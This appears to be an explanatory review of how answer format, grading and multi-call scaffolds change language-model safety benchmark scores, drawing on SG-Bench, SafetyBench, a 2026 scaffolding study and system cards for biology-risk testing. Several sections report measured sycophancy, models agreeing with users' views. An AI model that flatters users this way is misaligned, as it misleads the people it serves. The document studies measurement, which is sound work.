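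So learning to write an answer did little to help these models choose it. It is less clear whether they failed to recognise what was safe, because a model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it picked the safe reply in every ordering of the options. With two orderings, a model that guesses at random passes 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first option never passes. Three models scored below 25%, which looks more like a preference for a position than for harmful replies. The researchers describe this rule only for the safety questions, so the science questions may have been an easier test of the same skill. Many of the safe replies also began "I'm sorry", which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the models had memorised the style of a refusal, since such models should have spotted those replies easily.

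Wang and colleagues propose a corrected safety score, which is the share of questions a model gets right in both formats. Since the models rarely failed the open-ended version, the corrected score mostly reproduces the multiple-choice score. For Baichuan2-13B, which never failed the open-ended version, the two scores must be identical.

### A high correlation and a large gap

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *SafetyBench*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, and they report that its scores correlate strongly with how safely models write. They took 70 of the questions and rewrote each in two ways. One question was about how to stop food drying out in a microwave. An open-ended version just asked what to do. A "constrained" version listed several ideas, such as covering the food with a damp paper towel, and asked which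 were good. The researchers then judged the written answers by hand:

| Model | Chose correctly | Safe answer, constrained | Safe answer, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 76% | 91% |
| Baichuan2-chat-13B | 60% | 64% | 89% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 54% | 60% | 81% |
| internlm-chat-7B-v1.1 | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| Llama2-Chinese-chat-13B | 44% | 49% | 79% |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 23% | 39% | 76% |

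The correlation between models' scores for choosing answers and for writing them is 0.91. But a correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, and a model that scored 10 points higher at choosing scored only about 3 points higher at writing. The two papers' findings, that models write more safely than they choose and that the ranking stays similar, could therefore both be true.

The evidence about ranking is limited. With six models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. Wang and colleagues' published scores for 14 models give a correlation of only about 0.46, partly because nearly all of those models wrote safe answers, so there was little difference between them to predict.

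Some of the gap in the table also comes from how Zhang and colleagues picked the questions. They used only questions that at least one of the six models had answered incorrectly in multiple-choice format, which lowers the multiple-choice scores. GPT-4 got 79% of these questions right, compared with 89% of the full benchmark.

In the constrained version, models answered in their own words, yet their scores were much closer to their multiple-choice scores than to their open-ended ones. The difficulty seems to come less from answering with a letter than from being shown a bad idea. Users also show models bad ideas when they ask whether something they already plan to do is safe.

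### Matched items with models from 2026

The most detailed experiment on newer models is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. It put 220 matched items to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The safety items came from three benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, TruthfulQA, and a set of questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Two sets of factual questions served as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, and the differences come from unrounded scores:

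| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised the safety scores and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Lucky guesses explain part of the MMLU drop. Correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing among four options lowers it from 85.4% to about 80.5%, which roughly halves the gap. Three of the 50 questions still referred to the removed options. Without those three, the gap for single calls to a model fell from 8.8 points to 6.0.

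The effect of format on sycophancy scores varied widely between models. When the format changed from multiple choice, Opus 4.6's score rose from 42% to 75%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 57% to 60%. As a result, the least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 on multiple choice but Opus in the other format. Gringras concludes that format can reverse a ranking. But in the main part of the same study, which used about 500 sycophancy questions per model, Opus already led GPT-5.2 on multiple choice, by 49.0% to 42.5%. The reversal may therefore be due more to the 70 questions used to compare formats than to the format itself.

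### Two formats and two markers

It is tempting to say that the models behaved less sycophantically when they could answer freely. The experiment can't establish this, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the written ones. The measured difference is a sum:

difference = change in the model's answers + change in how strictly they are marked

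A lenient judge would raise scores even if the answers were no better, and a program that misread some answers would make multiple-choice scores too low. In a side experiment, Gringras found that a script had mistaken the word "I", as in "I can determine that", for the letter of an answer. Fixing this error shrank the gap between two software frameworks from 48 points to 15.

A judge can easily be lenient when grading answers to stereotype questions. Some BBQ passages don't give enough information to identify who did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that always hedged would do well on them. Hedging on these passages explains only about a fifth of the gap, because the open-ended score was also higher on the 28 items where the passage did give the answer, at 99.3% compared with 91.1%.

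The checks on the judge were weak. A language model reviewed 30 of the judge's BBQ verdicts and found none that were too lenient. GPT-5.2 re-marked 200 other answers and agreed with about 90% of the original marks, but those answers came from the main study rather than the open-ended part of the format experiment. The open-ended answers still need to be marked by people who don't know which model wrote them. Using the same marker for both formats would also help.

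### How splitting a task removed the options

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. Gringras' main study compared three scaffolds with single calls, using six models and 60,112 scored responses. Two of the scaffolds, one that let the model use simple tools and one that added a critic, changed the combined safety score by less than a percentage point on average. The third, called map-reduce, lowered the score from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

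Map-reduce uses one call to split a question into smaller questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one of these without seeing the original. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks an option. Gringras traced 150 questions through this process. About half had visible answer options at the start, but options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

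The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions on behalf of a multiple-choice test. To find out how much this mattered, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. The table shows how many answers were safe or correct:

| Model | Single call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
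| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The repaired prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

Losing the options lowered scores here, although open-ended scores on the same two benchmarks were higher in the format experiment. In that experiment, the model answered the whole question and a judge marked its text, whereas the final call in map-reduce still had to pick an option, using answers to questions that might have left out what separated the options. When three workers each received the full question, the results barely changed in either format, so using several calls is not harmful in itself.

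The averages also combine opposite effects. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the combined score by only 0.4 points, but Opus became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. In about half of the sycophancy questions, Opus's smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted agreeing with the user in 19% of those cases and 46% of the rest. This association may not be causal, because the questions where these details came up may have been harder to begin with.

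A company that deploys a model this way would get the worse results, whatever their cause. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model had lost its training against bias. A sensible first step is to read the input the model receives in each call.

### Can one number describe a model's safety?

Gringras also asked whether a model's average over the four benchmarks and four ways of running it is a reliable measure of how safe it is compared with other models. The answer is a coefficient between 0 and 1:

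reliability = lasting differences between models / (lasting differences between models + differences due to the choice of tests)

Lasting differences in overall safety accounted for an estimated 0.251 of the variance in models' average scores. The published figures suggest that models typically differed by about 2.6 percentage points in lasting, overall safety, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds shifted their averages by about 4.5 points. If that is right, a model that ranks first on this average could easily rank third on another set of tests that seemed just as reasonable.

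The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 0, where the average could not be used to predict how the models would rank on other tests of this kind, to 0.879, where the ranking would mostly hold. The interval is this wide because the calculation uses only five models and four benchmarks. Leaving out the sycophancy questions raises the estimate to 0.58, and restoring the records that Gringras had excluded lowers it to 0.

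The result means that nobody should approve or reject a model based on this combined safety score, but it doesn't prove that combined scores are worthless in general. The calculation did not vary answer format separately, so the result doesn't measure the effect of format. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice.

### Tests of dangerous knowledge

A high score is good on most safety benchmarks, but developers also test whether a model knows enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, and a high score on those tests is a reason for stronger safeguards. If multiple-choice questions inflate knowledge scores, they make a model look more dangerous than it is.

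OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model built for biology research, describes how the company turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones. The questions come from ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a common published procedure with a serious mistake added, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI says it changed the format to make the test harder and more realistic. A scientist whose experiment has failed doesn't get a list of possible causes that includes the right one. The open-ended version also appears in the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

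The realism is a clear improvement, but whether a harder test is better depends on what the developer wants to conclude. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of a system card from when ProtocolQA was still multiple choice, asks whether the test was clearly easier than helping a novice. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A low score can rule out a danger only if the test is easier than the dangerous task. A harder test therefore makes a high score more worrying but a low score less reassuring. The developer also has to reset any pass mark and redo any human comparison from the multiple-choice version.

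The other biology tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 use a mix of formats. OpenAI added 156 short-answer questions about unpublished procedures, written by scientists who had used those procedures. A test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons is still multiple choice, and a virology test asks the model to select every correct option. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, also uses select-all questions and written answers marked against a rubric. With five options, a select-all question has 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on a single-answer question.

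In an open-ended test, a tester can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge, so refusals should be counted separately. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. Neither figure measures its ability to answer the prompts it refused. This distinction is especially important for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because OpenAI trained it to answer advanced biology questions that other models might refuse and relies mainly on restricting who can use it.

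### What a score from one format can support

Safety scores from a single format can show which of two versions of a model did better on a test, so Gringras goes too far in calling such scores uninterpretable. The comparison does require both versions to get the same questions and the same marking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely in difficult conversations based on real use, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

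A high score on open-ended questions is evidence that a chatbot writes safe replies to similar requests, but not that it can recognise harm. The models in SG-Bench nearly always answered safely, yet many of them often misjudged whether a given reply was safe. A test that shows the model the possible answers is more relevant to a moderation system, or to an agent that has to choose between possible actions. A low score on such a test is a reason for concern, provided that the tester has shuffled the options and checked that the model can answer harmless questions in the same format.

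Claims about a model's absolute score are much weaker. On the same 60 BBQ questions, GPT-5.2 gave unbiased answers 99% of the time when it wrote its answers and 90% of the time when it chose from options. A report that gives either figure should also name the answer format and the grader.

For dangerous knowledge, the better format depends on the claim. To argue that a model can't help with a weapon, a developer should start with multiple-choice questions, because they are easier than short-answer ones. If the model does no better than chance on them but does well on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology, it probably lacks the dangerous knowledge. A low short-answer score is weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised the right answer in a list, or might have known it and refused to give it. To argue that a model can help, a high multiple-choice score isn't enough,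 because choosing the right fix for a failed experiment from a list is much easier than working out what went wrong in a laboratory.
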